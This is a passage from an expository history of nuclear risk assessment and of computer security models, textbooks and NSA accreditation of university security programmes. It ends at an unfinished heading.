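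Most readers saw only the executive summary, whose charts compared the risk from reactors with that from hurricanes, air crashes and meteors. In 1974 Dixy Lee Ray, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Rasmussen's team had to estimate the odds for reactors from incomplete records and expert judgement, whereas poker odds can be calculated exactly.

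### A sound method with unreliable numbers

Representative Morris Udall complained to the NRC that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The agency appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, who spent a year reviewing the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error range was too narrow.

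The reviewers criticized Rasmussen's study for a shortage of data, faulty statistics and poor treatment of failures with a common cause. They were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as his team had concluded. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly, and thought the executive summary described the report poorly. Their more basic objection was that nobody can prove that a set of trees includes every possible accident.

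Yet Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They argued that analysts could use the trees to work out how accidents might unfold, even without good failure data. One member of the group, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than operating experience had already shown. When Rasmussen's team reported its estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, American power reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt.

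The nuclear industry's researchers agreed with outside experts that the study's stated uncertainty was much too small, but disagreed with them about the direction of its error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on earlier critiques by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund. It concluded that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high, which would make reactors safer than Rasmussen's team had thought, and that the error range was too small by a factor of 13.

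On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable, according to the policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The agency nevertheless supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. Staff could use the method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's estimates.

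Few people outside the NRC noticed the distinction. A New York Times headline said the NRC had revoked its support for the study. On television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* presented the decision as an admission that some official reassurance had been unfounded. Replying to a letter that month, the NRC explained that it had not withdrawn support for the study as a whole.

### Three Mile Island

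Early on 28 March 1979, pumps in the secondary cooling system failed at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not work either, because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public.

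This was a small leak made worse by human error, which Rasmussen's team had identified as an important kind of accident. They had also correctly predicted that a containment building would hold most of the radioactivity from a badly damaged core. But they had not found this particular sequence, in which operators turned off the pumps. The plant of this general type that they studied had a different manufacturer's reactor and different steam generators, so Bartel cautions against comparing the sequences directly.

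The accident supported the team's account of how cores melt more than their estimate of how often they melt. If American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, the estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years implied a 2.5 percent chance that any core would have melted. At the top of the team's own error range, the chance was about 12 percent. One partial melt cannot show whether the estimate was right, but it fits better with the wider uncertainty that Lewis and colleagues wanted.

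After the January statement, probabilistic risk assessment had a bad reputation but still had official support. The statement itself supported the method, and the NRC's staff had orders to write procedures for using it by the end of June. Wellock therefore exaggerates in writing that the method was "dead" until Three Mile Island revived it two months later. The accident probably mattered most because it made the staff's orders urgent. The official inquiries that followed called for more risk assessment, and researchers began new studies of human error, fires and earthquakes.

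### Into the rules and the classroom

By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered the method important for reviewing licences, judging new designs and choosing what to research and inspect. The rules changed more slowly. In 1975 Rasmussen's team had identified a complete loss of electricity at a plant as a serious danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule about it until 1988.

The NRC took more care over the study's successor, which covered five plants. According to the NRC, it published a first draft for public comment in 1987, changed it substantially, and sent a second draft to two sets of reviewers in 1989. The final 1990 version gave results similar to Rasmussen's but found the plants somewhat safer. In 1995 the agency decided to use risk assessment more in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and methods allowed. It then issued guides on using risk assessment to change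 a plant's licence (1998) and on judging an assessment's technical quality (2004).

The design-basis accident remained in use after these changes. The 1995 policy described risk assessment as a complement to the older approach, and many rules still depend on pipe breaks and other accidents chosen in advance. In 2012 an NRC report recommended a formal framework based on managing risk, but by 2016 the agency had taken no policy action on it. An engineer who wants to work on reactor safety in the United States has to learn both methods.

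Historians have recorded the change in teaching less fully than the change in regulation. Wolfe (2013), reviewing *The Neutron's Children*, Johnston's later book on nuclear engineers, notes that it deals more with how Three Mile Island affected their public image than with how they managed risk. Some pioneers of risk assessment brought it into universities themselves. John Garrick wrote a doctoral thesis on fault trees for reactors at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Rasmussen taught at MIT, where teachers later used the study's figures in lessons on containment buildings. Working engineers could learn risk assessment at workshops. EPRI described two of these in a report on its effort to spread the method.

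Textbooks could be years behind. *Nuclear Reactor Engineering* (Glasstone and Sesonske, 1981) updated a book with earlier versions from 1955, 1963 and 1967. A class using the 1967 version in early 1979 would have been learning from a book published five years before Rasmussen's study began. The government also influenced this text, since Glasstone and Sesonske prepared it under the auspices of the Department of Energy, which received the copyright and royalties. Glasstone and Edlund's students in 1952 had no chapter on reactor safety, but after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 at least one introductory textbook included one, with sections on emergency cooling, containment, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

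The accident also led the industry to found new training organizations for plant staff. It gave teachers of nuclear engineering a detailed case in which a maintenance error, a stuck valve and a confusing control panel together destroyed a reactor.

### Do the numbers create false confidence?

*The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) is a book-length critique of Rasmussen's study by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The group has criticised later studies too. In one report, it objected that plant owners counted only damage to the reactor core and ignored the dangerous used fuel stored nearby. It also objected that the NRC made owners calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations. Leaving out a hazard lowers the calculated probability, and readers can't tell from the result alone what was left out.

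A precise figure can also make people less careful. Operators who believe that a meltdown is a one-in-20,000 event may not take an odd reading seriously. Critics could also point to NASA, which had become disillusioned with fault trees, because of the large uncertainties in their results, at about the time the nuclear industry adopted them. The NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safety raised concerns about how staff were using risk assessment in their decisions, and by 1992 the NRC had a working group on the method in response.

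Defenders reply that the critics' best examples are misuses of the method. Wellock argues that risk assessment became more useful once its users no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could focus on making them safer. *Book Review*, a LessWrong review of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, finds a similar message in it, that nuclear safety has improved gradually, largely through better quantification. The NRC's 2004 guide on technical quality also answers part of the complaint about standards.

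The critics are right that the total risk figure for a plant is unreliable, because it omits accidents nobody has thought of and includes every error in the estimates for the plant's parts. But designers who use only the design-basis approach can also miss accidents, and they have no estimate of how likely the omitted ones are. Probabilistic risk assessment is more reliable when engineers use it to compare two designs or find a plant's weakest point, because many of the same errors affect both sides of a comparison.

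The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* accepts one use of this kind, which is to judge how serious it is when inspectors find that an emergency pump has been broken for some time. In the example above, a plant with one broken pump depends entirely on the other, so its chance of having no backup cooling rises from about 1 in 925 to 1 in 100. Both figures are rough, but a ninefold increase is a good reason to repair the pump quickly.

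## How computer security's first models were adopted and challenged

Nuclear engineers learned to estimate how often their safety systems would fail. The first theorists of computer security hoped to avoid such estimates by proving mathematically that a computer could not leak secrets. The US Air Force paid for much of their work, and their theory followed military rules for classified documents so closely that banks and other businesses later found little use for it.

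### Secret files on a shared computer

Before time-sharing, computers ran one job after another, and an agency with secrets could keep its machine in a locked vault. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from terminals in different buildings. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes the problem this created for the Air Force's Military Airlift Command. Most of its flights were unclassified, but it occasionally used the same planes and crews for secret missions. By 1970 it wanted to keep classified and unclassified records on one computer, which staff without security clearance would also use.

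Nobody knew how to do this safely. In 1972 a panel led by the consultant James Anderson reported that official teams of attackers had succeeded every time they tried to get past a system's controls. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), the panel estimated that this problem cost the Air Force $100 million a year and proposed spending $8 million on research.

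Major Roger Schell, who had commissioned the panel, saw little point in repairing holes one at a time. Even if an attack failed, a more imaginative attacker might succeed. Schell wanted a *security kernel*, a small core of software that would check every request for a file, and a mathematical definition of security. An evaluator could then check the kernel against the definition instead of trying to think of every possible attack. David Bell, of the MITRE Corporation, helped develop the definition. According to CERIAS, he was assigned to produce a mathematical model of computer security and given no other details.

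### No reading up, no writing down

Bell and a colleague, Leonard LaPadula, developed their model between 1972 and 1976. It gives every file a classification, such as unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, and every user a clearance on the same scale. It has two main rules:

- **No reading up.** Users, and the programs they run, may not read a file classified above the user's clearance.
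- **No writing down.** A program that has one file open for reading may write to another only if the other file's classification is at least as high.

The rule on writing depends on what the program is reading at the time, though people often summarise it as a ban on writing below one's clearance. Offices that used paper trusted cleared staff not to copy secrets into public files. Bell and LaPadula could not trust programs in the same way, because a program might be a *Trojan horse*, which does its visible job while secretly doing something else.

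Suppose the airlift computer holds a secret mission plan and a public cargo timetable. A clerk with no clearance tries to open the plan, and the system blocks this as reading up. An officer with secret clearance then opens the plan in a text editor that an enemy has tampered with. The editor tries to copy the plan into the timetable, where the clerk could read it. The rule on reading doesn't prevent this, because the officer may read both files, but the system blocks the copy as writing down. The officer can still update the timetable in a new session with no secret files open.

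The clerk may also add lines to the mission plan, even false ones, without being able to see it. This breaks neither rule because the information moves upwards, so the model protects the plan's secrecy but not its accuracy.

Bell and LaPadula also proved the Basic Security Theorem. If a system starts in a secure state, and every change it permits leads to another secure state, it stays secure. Designers could therefore check each kind of change once, without tracing every possible history of the machine. The model was easy to teach, since students could learn the rules in minutes and practise them on any pair of files.

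The model was harder to use in real systems. A program that sends documents to printers has to handle files at every level, so designers had to exempt it from the rule on writing and show separately that it was trustworthy. They also found *covert channels*, which are ways of passing information that the model does not cover. For example, many systems stop anyone from changing a file while someone else is reading it. A Trojan horse with access to the mission plan could open the timetable to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. The clerk's program would read the signal by checking whether it could change the timetable. In the 1970s designers could slow such channels but not remove them all.

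John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, attacked the theorem itself. He imagined a "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest level, so that everyone can read everything without breaking either rule. McLean (1987) concluded in *Reasoning About Security Models* that describing secure states is not enough to define a secure system. Bell (1988) replied in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* that the model was an abstraction for studying a problem, like the models physicists and engineers use, and that a critic had mistaken it for something more fundamental.

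That defence is fair for a research tool, but the model's military sponsors had expected much more. In 1979 Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel built to such a model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never considered.

### The Orange Book

In the late 1970s the Pentagon official Stephen Walker changed the government's plan from paying contractors to build secure systems to grading the products that computer companies already sold. The National Security Agency (NSA) published the grading rules in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. The final edition followed in December 1985, and NIST (1985) lists it with later companion guides. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer describes the book as a distillation of what many researchers considered the soundest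 proven principles.

| Grade | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection | – |
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, and a record of who did what | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels on files, with compulsory rules like Bell and LaPadula's | 28 |
| B2 | A clearly documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
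| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A mathematical proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

The counts come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of some products. Even A1 required a proof only of the design. Checking the finished program line by line was too slow, since highly trained specialists could verify perhaps two to six lines a day.

The people running the scheme expected companies to start at C2, learn about labels at B1, nicknamed "mandatory access control training wheels", and then move up to the higher grades. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, originally sold fewer than 30 copies. Digital Equipment began planning a secure shared computer in 1981 but was not ready for full outside testing until late 1989. By then many customers had moved to individual workstations,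 and the company cancelled the product. From 1987, government policy promoted the modest C2 grade under the slogan "C2 by '92".

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it led researchers into "blind alleys" such as formal models of compulsory rules. He is not a neutral judge, since he reviewed the book before publication and later decided to cancel Digital's product. But MacKenzie and Pottinger, a sociologist and a computer scientist, also describe a market in which secure products were expensive and, by the time they received a grade, out of date. Lipner acknowledges that the features C2 required are common today, though companies might have added them anyway.

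### What a business wants to protect

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that the military had defined security too narrowly. They said that businesses also have secrets but worry more about fraud and error, and so want *integrity*, meaning that nobody can change data improperly.

Suppose a clerk wants to pay £9,000 to a supplier that does not exist. Every payment record at the company is confidential, and the clerk is cleared to work with them. The clerk opens the payments file in a text editor, types in the false supplier and saves the file. Bell and LaPadula's rules allow this because the clerk has read and written at a single level.

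Clark and Wilson would stop it with two ideas from bookkeeping. The first, the *well-formed transaction*, lets people change important data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent. The clerk therefore can't change the payments file with a text editor. The approved payment program releases money only if an order, a delivery note and an invoice match, and it records what it did in a log that nobody can rewrite.

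The other idea, *separation of duty*, divides a task among several people. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. The clerk may create orders, but a colleague in the warehouse must record the delivery and someone in accounts must approve the payment. The person who certifies the programs and draws up the list may not run those programs.

These rules have gaps too. The fraud still works if the clerk, the warehouse and the accounts office conspire, or if the person who certified the payment program missed a flaw. The rules also do little to stop an employee who can see the payment records from telling a competitor about them, whereas Bell and LaPadula's rules would at least stop a program from copying the records into a public file.

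The argument spread quickly, and in October 1987 security specialists met at Bentley College in Massachusetts to discuss Clark and Wilson's paper, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records. MITRE had modelled integrity in the early 1970s, but it had always received less attention than secrecy. Researchers later wrote rules for other customers. *Security Policies*, a survey on the Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson's website, covers Clark and Wilson's model alongside the "Chinese Wall", which keeps consultants away from the files of rival clients, and a policy from the British Medical Association.

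### How the banks lost money

Clark and Wilson had based their argument on what businesses want, while Ross Anderson (no relation to the panel's James Anderson) studied how businesses' systems failed. In 1992 customers were suing British banks over "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine withdrawals that they said they had not made. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), Anderson recalls that 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million, and that he was an expert witness while still a research student. For *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analysed victims' statements and searched the literature.

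In one case a bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card on a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank's posted statements omitted anything already shown on a cash-machine statement, so the clerk could hide the thefts. When the customer finally complained, the bank did not believe her, and it discovered the thief only because he confessed. Another bank gave all its customers the same PIN through a programming error. A third stored the encrypted PIN on the card without tying it to the account number, so thieves could put someone else's account number on their own card and empty that account using their own PIN.

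Banks also undermined their own safeguards. To protect the secret key that generated PINs, a bank would split another key between two branch officials, who were supposed to type in their halves separately. Many managers gave both halves to the maintenance engineer because they disliked waiting and some thought typing was beneath them.

A 1994 magazine version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* counted only two skilled technical attacks among hundreds of documented failures. The main causes of phantom withdrawals were program errors, theft of cards from the post and theft by bank staff. Anderson concluded that designers had the wrong *threat model*, or set of assumptions about who would attack and how. When cash machines were new, companies had hired experts from government, who prepared for attackers with the skills of a foreign intelligence agency.

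Anderson was working for the customers, and his collection of complaints and court cases was not a random sample. Skilled thieves may also be better at avoiding detection. But evidence from military and government security supported his main finding. At a Cambridge workshop in April 1993, a senior NSA scientist said the vast majority of security failures came from implementation details. A survey of American defence organisations had also found few, if any, working systems that made effective use of their Orange Book components.

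Anderson also noticed that the law affected how careful banks were. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was lying. British banks usually told customers that they were mistaken or dishonest, or that a relative had robbed them. British banks therefore had less reason to fix their systems, and their dishonest staff knew nobody was likely to investigate. A British minister put the error rate at no more than one transaction in 1.5 million, but during the lawsuit the official estimate rose to one in 34,000. Anderson guessed it was one in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have almost a one in four chance of a problem.

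### Two textbooks

Anderson developed these observations into a textbook, *Security Engineering* (2001). Its contents differ greatly from those of Dorothy Denning's *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982).

After an introduction, Denning's book has two chapters on cryptography and one each on access controls, information flow and inference. The access controls chapter covers who may open which file. The information flow chapter covers where data can go after a program has read it, which was the subject of Denning's doctorate. The inference chapter covers problems such as how to publish average salaries without revealing one person's pay. A student can state the problems in all of these chapters mathematically and often solve them on paper.

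Anderson kept cryptography, access control and Bell and LaPadula's model, but put them alongside chapters on banking, burglar alarms, nuclear command, tamper-resistant hardware, telephone fraud and management. Students learned what each system was for, who attacked it and how it had failed. The second edition (2008) added a chapter on usability and psychology near the front and another on economics. In the economics chapter, Anderson generalised the lesson of the cash machines, that security tends to be poor when the people who could improve it do not bear the losses from its failures.

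The books were published 19 years apart, and the internet explains some of the differences between them. Denning also had far fewer documented failures to write about, because banks and governments kept theirs secret. Still, Denning's book alone would have prepared students well to analyse the encryption in a cash machine but poorly to notice a fraud like the Hastings clerk's. Anderson's would have taught them many more ways for a system to fail, but given them less practice with proofs.

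### Is security a science?

Security researchers still disagree about how much a proof can show. According to *Science of Security* (Van Oorschot, 2018), the NSA began sponsoring a "science of security" in 2008, and several government programmes and reports followed. In 2017, Herley and van Oorschot reviewed the results in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* and found no agreement on what "scientific" meant.

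Some of the researchers they quote want more mathematics. The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk, for example, argues that no experiment can show that an attack on a cipher is impossible, so proving this requires a formal model. Others want more data and point to studies in which people failed to use encrypted email or notice browser warnings as the designers had expected.

Drawing on the philosophy of science, Herley and van Oorschot reply to the mathematicians that a proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, but only observation can show whether a real system satisfies them. A bank might prove that nobody can work out a PIN without the key, but the proof would not help if a branch manager had given the key away. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they also want researchers to make claims that evidence could refute. Someone who says that a new password rule makes accounts safer should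 be able to say what break-in figures would prove them wrong. They found these practices surprisingly rare in security research, including in work funded as "science of security".

Spring, Moore and Pym took the opposite view the same year in *Practicing a Science of Security*. They examined five common complaints about security research, including that security has no laws of nature and that nobody can repeat its experiments. They argued that many of these complaints rely on logical empiricism, an early twentieth-century philosophy that later philosophers have largely modified or rejected. In their view, security research is already scientific, and people should ask why its results are unsatisfactory.

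The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Herley and van Oorschot also reject the excuse that security is too unusual to be scientific because its opponents adapt, and they accept that Popper's test leaves many grey areas. Both papers treat the field's results as disappointing. Spring and colleagues have the better case for calling security a science, since biology and geology also have few universal laws. Herley and van Oorschot's complaint about research habits would hold even if everyone called the field a science.

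The complaint also applies to teaching. *Make Security Scientific Again* (Swierzy and Pohl, 2025), the basis for a 2025 seminar at the University of Bonn, observes that typical bachelor's and master's courses include little scientific training, so most researchers learn about methods during their doctorates.

### What the courses kept

Some of the field's most durable ideas are neither theorems nor experimental findings. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, of MIT, published eight principles for designing secure systems:

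| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple enough to check |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless someone has granted it |
| Complete mediation | Check every request for access |
| Open design | Do not depend on keeping the design secret |
| Separation of privilege | Where possible, require two keys or two people |
| Least privilege | Give users and programs only the access they need |
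| Least common mechanism | Minimise what different users share |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy enough that people use it properly |

The principles have remained useful partly because they do not depend on a particular customer or attacker. Schell's kernel was an attempt at economy of mechanism and complete mediation, and Clark and Wilson's divided payments are a form of separation of privilege. The bank managers who gave away both halves of a key had a procedure that was not psychologically acceptable. Like the four principles of bioethics, these eight can conflict, and designers have to judge how much inconvenience a second key is worth. The online textbook for CS 161, the security course at the University of California, Berkeley, still teaches least privilege, complete mediation and fail-safe defaults. It also teaches students that "security is economics" and that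 they should consider human factors, much as Anderson did.

Bell and LaPadula's model has also stayed in courses, though teachers no longer have to present it as the definition of security. In *Lecture 4*, Hook (2006) taught it from another author's textbook slides, asked students when they would choose such a restrictive model, and sent them to Anderson's book for the standard criticisms. Purdue University students were still learning the model in spring 2018, when *Topic 5* listed Bell's own retrospective among the readings. Anderson's attack on the military threat model, *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, also became course material, with a copy in a course folder at the University of Texas.

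## What accreditation does to a curriculum

A university whose security degree has the NSA's approval must keep teaching the topics it listed in its application, whereas teachers who still assign Bell and LaPadula's model can drop it next term if they find something better. The agency's Centers of Academic Excellence (CAE) programme began with seven universities in 1999 and now covers more than 400 colleges and universities. Eugene Spafford, who had urged the government to support such centres, became one of the programme's best-known critics.

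### Mapping courses to a government list

When the NSA set up the programme in late 1998, American universities had no agreed security curriculum to judge applicants against. The agency instead used training standards from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) for the people who ran and protected the government's own systems. *An Academic Perspective on the CNSS Standards*, a survey of universities that had met them, examines the standards numbered 4011 to 4016. Each was for a particular kind of job. One version of 4014 was for systems security officers, according to SC Media's *Information assurance centers of excellence*.

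A university first had to *map* its courses to the standards, which meant recording where each item was taught. For example, if one item was the safe disposal of old disks, the university might point to a lecture in week nine of its operating systems course, and that would satisfy the item however good or bad the lecture was. The certifiers checked only that every item was included. In CERIAS's *Centers of ... Adequacy, Revisited* (2010), Spafford quotes their own statement that the process "does not address the quality of the presentation of the material".

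Once the university had certified courses, it could apply for designation as a centre. In 2006 designation lasted three years, and the NSA explained that a university then had to reapply under stricter criteria. By 2009 the agency had extended the term to five years.

The number of centres grew from 7 in 1999 to 94 in 2008. The NSA counted 312 in December 2019, about 5 percent of American colleges, and *Cybersecurity Study Programs* (2024) gives 444 for July 2024. Most are designated in cyber defence. Only 23 held the more technical designation in cyber operations in July 2026, according to Alliance for Fort Gordon's *National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity Designation Ceremony* (2026). CAE Community's *Designation Ceremonies* lists 30 institutions newly designated in cyber defence in 2026, from Duke University to small community colleges.

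### Why Purdue left

Purdue was one of the first seven centres, but its staff nearly gave up the designation in 2004. In 2007 they learned that they could renew the designation only if they renewed their course certificates by the end of August. Nobody was willing to spend the hours required. Spafford wrote that they could have faked some of the mapping, as they knew other universities had done, but they would not consider it. The designation lapsed in 2008.

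In an explanation published through CERIAS, Spafford gave other reasons more weight than the paperwork. He thought the country had perhaps a dozen excellent centres at most, and certainly not 94. A university could qualify by offering some courses and stocking a small library collection, so he suggested calling them "Centers of Adequacy" instead. The label also hurt the field, because some outsiders had compared the strongest and weakest centres and concluded that if all of them were excellent, security could not be much of a discipline.

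Spafford's second objection was that the CNSS standards were for training, and Purdue was trying to educate people. The standards were designed to train system operators, but Purdue also wanted to produce designers, researchers and investigators. A commercial class lasting a few days might meet some of the standards. In nine years, no graduate had asked Purdue for proof of meeting them because an employer wanted it.

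In nearly ten years, the designation had not brought any money either. Spafford calculated that if the government divided an extra $5 million among 100 centres, each would get $50,000, which might pay for one student after the university took its overheads. If there were only ten centres, each would get $500,000, enough to make some difference.

His most serious complaint was that a government agency was now shaping security courses around its own needs. No mathematics department, he wrote, would base its courses on what the tax authorities want their auditors to know. He thought the agency's influence had probably discouraged academics from discussing a common curriculum of their own.

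A former director of another centre, who signed himself only as Steve, described in a comment how this had worked in practice. His university reworked some carefully planned courses to match the CNSS topics, and in doing so "moved further from organizing around ideas to organizing around tasks". He thought the results still had educational value, but less than the courses he could have built without the list. This is one person's recollection, but it is the most direct evidence that the standards changed what students learned rather than just labelling existing courses.

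Matt Bishop, whose research group was at Davis, another of the first seven centres, took a less drastic position. In *A Critical Analysis of the Centers of Academic Excellence Program*, Bishop and Taylor (2009) observed that the government called the programme a success while participants had criticised it for years. They described its most serious problems and proposed fixes so that the designation would represent real excellence. Purdue had hoped its departure would start a wider movement away from the programme, but Spafford reported two years later that other universities had been apathetic.

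### What smaller colleges gained, and why Purdue came back

Other universities had good reasons to stay. Spafford himself accepted that small colleges and new programmes could use the designation to show that they met a minimum standard, and perhaps to get more resources locally. Steve's university had struggled to attract students, and the letters "NSA" helped, as did a commendation from the state governor. But most of the students who got in touch wanted training and certificates and had little interest in research.

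Melissa Dark, a colleague of Spafford's at Purdue, publicly disagreed with him. She saw the programme mainly as an attempt to build a community of institutions that cared about security, and thought it was bound to be difficult to find a name that appealed to all of them. A more modest name would not have drawn many applicants. Spafford replied that he also wanted to build the community, but by more candid means.

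Purdue returned to the programme in 2010 with a newer designation for research, which did not require the course mapping Spafford had objected to. A few people put the application together in an afternoon from existing reports. Spafford had not changed his mind about the programme, which now had 125 centres, but some funders had begun to ask applicants either to hold a designation or to document at length that they were equivalent. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had no designation, therefore had to document its equivalence, while a community college with one qualified automatically. Purdue's staff decided that standing by their principles took too much time when they wrote grant proposals.

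This is a mild form of lock-in. Purdue had a strong reputation and thought little of the label, but it still found membership less of a burden than staying out once other agencies had started using the list, as the federal scholarship scheme does now.

In CERIAS's *An Anniversary of Continuing Excellence* (2019), Spafford wrote that most of his criticisms still held, especially of the word "excellence" and the burden of applying. But he also said the centres had undeniably improved and standardised their programmes towards "much-needed common goals". He was also pleased with the progress towards a standard undergraduate curriculum, which he had once feared the programme would prevent.

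### The rules in 2026

The NSA has since replaced the old training standards with *knowledge units*, each a group of related topics and learning outcomes. Applicants still have to map their courses to them. *A Guide for Mapping Courses to KUs*, written soon after the change, told applicants to supply evidence for every topic and objective in the required units.

NSA's *Designation/Re-designation Requirements and Application Process For CAE-Cyber Defense (CAE-CD)* (2025) contains the current rules. A college must first get one of its programmes validated. A bachelor's programme must cover 22 knowledge units: three foundational units, five from a technical or non-technical core, and 14 that the college picks from an approved list. Only compulsory courses count, so that no student can miss a unit. At least three courses must include laboratory work. A new applicant's programme must have run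 for three years, and one year of students must have completed it.

The college then applies for designation as an institution, and reports to the agency every year afterwards. Designation does not guarantee funding. If the college misses an application deadline by 15 days, the agency puts it on probation and it cannot apply for the programme's grants.

These rules answer some of Spafford's objections. Academics from designated colleges help assess applications, and a working group of them reviews the requirements with the agency every year. Colleges must also submit students' work, show how well students met each of the programme's goals, and say what they plan to improve. The reviewers therefore see some evidence of learning, though they still depend mostly on documents chosen by the applicant.

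Changing a validated programme is harder. Suppose a college covers three of its 22 units in a compulsory course on network defence, and wants to replace that course with one on protecting AI systems. It must either move the three units into other compulsory courses or get a second programme validated before changing the original. The rules encourage colleges to keep up with technology, but a small department with one programme and four teachers may decide that keeping an out-of-date course is less trouble than a second application.

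The agency has responded to AI by adding to its existing designation scheme. A draft from December 2024, NSA's *Program Validation Requirements and Application Process For Cyber AI Programs of Study* (2024), creates two new kinds of programme, one on securing AI systems and one on using AI for security. Applicants still map their courses to knowledge units. A programme can apply as soon as it exists, without a three-year wait, but its college must already hold a designation in cyber defence or cyber operations. CAE Community's *The National CAE in Cybersecurity Program* now lists Cyber AI as a new type of designation.

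### More graduates, but are they better?

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used federal figures on completed courses to compare designated colleges with others. In 2020 designated colleges awarded 40 percent of all American bachelor's degrees but 50 percent of those in security and related fields. For the two-year associate's degree, the shares were 24 and 32 percent. Between 2010 and 2020 designated colleges more than tripled the number of security bachelor's degrees they awarded each year and doubled the number of associate's degrees, while other colleges came to award fewer associate's degrees in the field.

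CSET treats this as a success and wants Congress to fund the programme regularly. The figures do not show that designation caused the growth, because a college already expanding its security teaching has more reason to apply and more to put in its application. They also cover the number of graduates but not what those graduates can do, and CSET acknowledges that there is little data on the programme's effectiveness. In December 2026 George Mason University, another of the NSA's original seven centres, joined six other institutions in studying the programme's effects on the workforce and the economy, according to Newsroom America's *George Mason University Named Regional Cybersecurity Education Hub* (2026).

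Some well-regarded programmes have no NSA validation. The NSA had validated only six of the 17 American security programmes that *Cybersecurity Study Programs* examined. That fits Spafford's view that the designation matters less to universities with a reputation of their own.

### Three lists from outside the NSA

The academic curriculum that Spafford wanted appeared nine years after Purdue left. Four computing organisations, led by the Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society, published *Cybersecurity Curricula 2017*, usually called CSEC2017. It divides the subject into eight areas: the security of data, software, components, connections, systems, people, organisations and society. It also names ideas that belong in all of them, such as risk and adversarial thinking (working out what an attacker would do). The areas on people, organisations and society have more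 in common with Ross Anderson's textbook than with Dorothy Denning's.

CSEC2017 is only guidance, but in 2019 ABET, the main American accreditor of engineering and computing degrees, introduced requirements for security degrees built around the same eight areas. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) likens ABET's approach to the NSA's, since both require a set of topics and let universities decide which courses cover them. ABET's requirements are much less detailed, however, so a teacher can satisfy "software security" in many ways and switch between them without asking anyone.

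Britain's list, the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), is closer to a free encyclopedia than to a syllabus. The government funds it and the University of Bristol coordinates it. Specialists write each chapter, other specialists review it, and the public can comment. The first full version, in 2019, had 19 areas, and a 2021 revision added two more, on applied cryptography and formal methods.

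The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, now uses CyBOK to certify degrees. Universities that apply have to show how their courses cover it, though CyBOK itself requires nothing of them. The scheme was still small when CyBOK appeared. *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) counted 15 fully accredited one-year master's degrees and only one ordinary undergraduate degree in cybersecurity. The NCSC's standards were then linked to American recommendations.

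| List | What a university must do | How the list changes |
|---|---|---|
| CAE cyber defence | Map compulsory courses to 22 knowledge units for a bachelor's degree | The NSA and academics review it every year |
| CSEC2017 | Nothing, as it is guidance | A new task force would have to write a new edition |
| ABET criteria | Cover topics in eight broad areas | ABET issues criteria yearly and invites comment on changes |
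| CyBOK | Nothing, unless it wants NCSC certification | Editors can revise or add one area at a time |

CyBOK is the easiest of the four to keep up to date, because it can add a new discovery in cryptography without first needing agreement about law or human behaviour. The NSA's list is also reviewed frequently, but each change may require hundreds of colleges to revisit their mapping.

### Six headings for nuclear engineers

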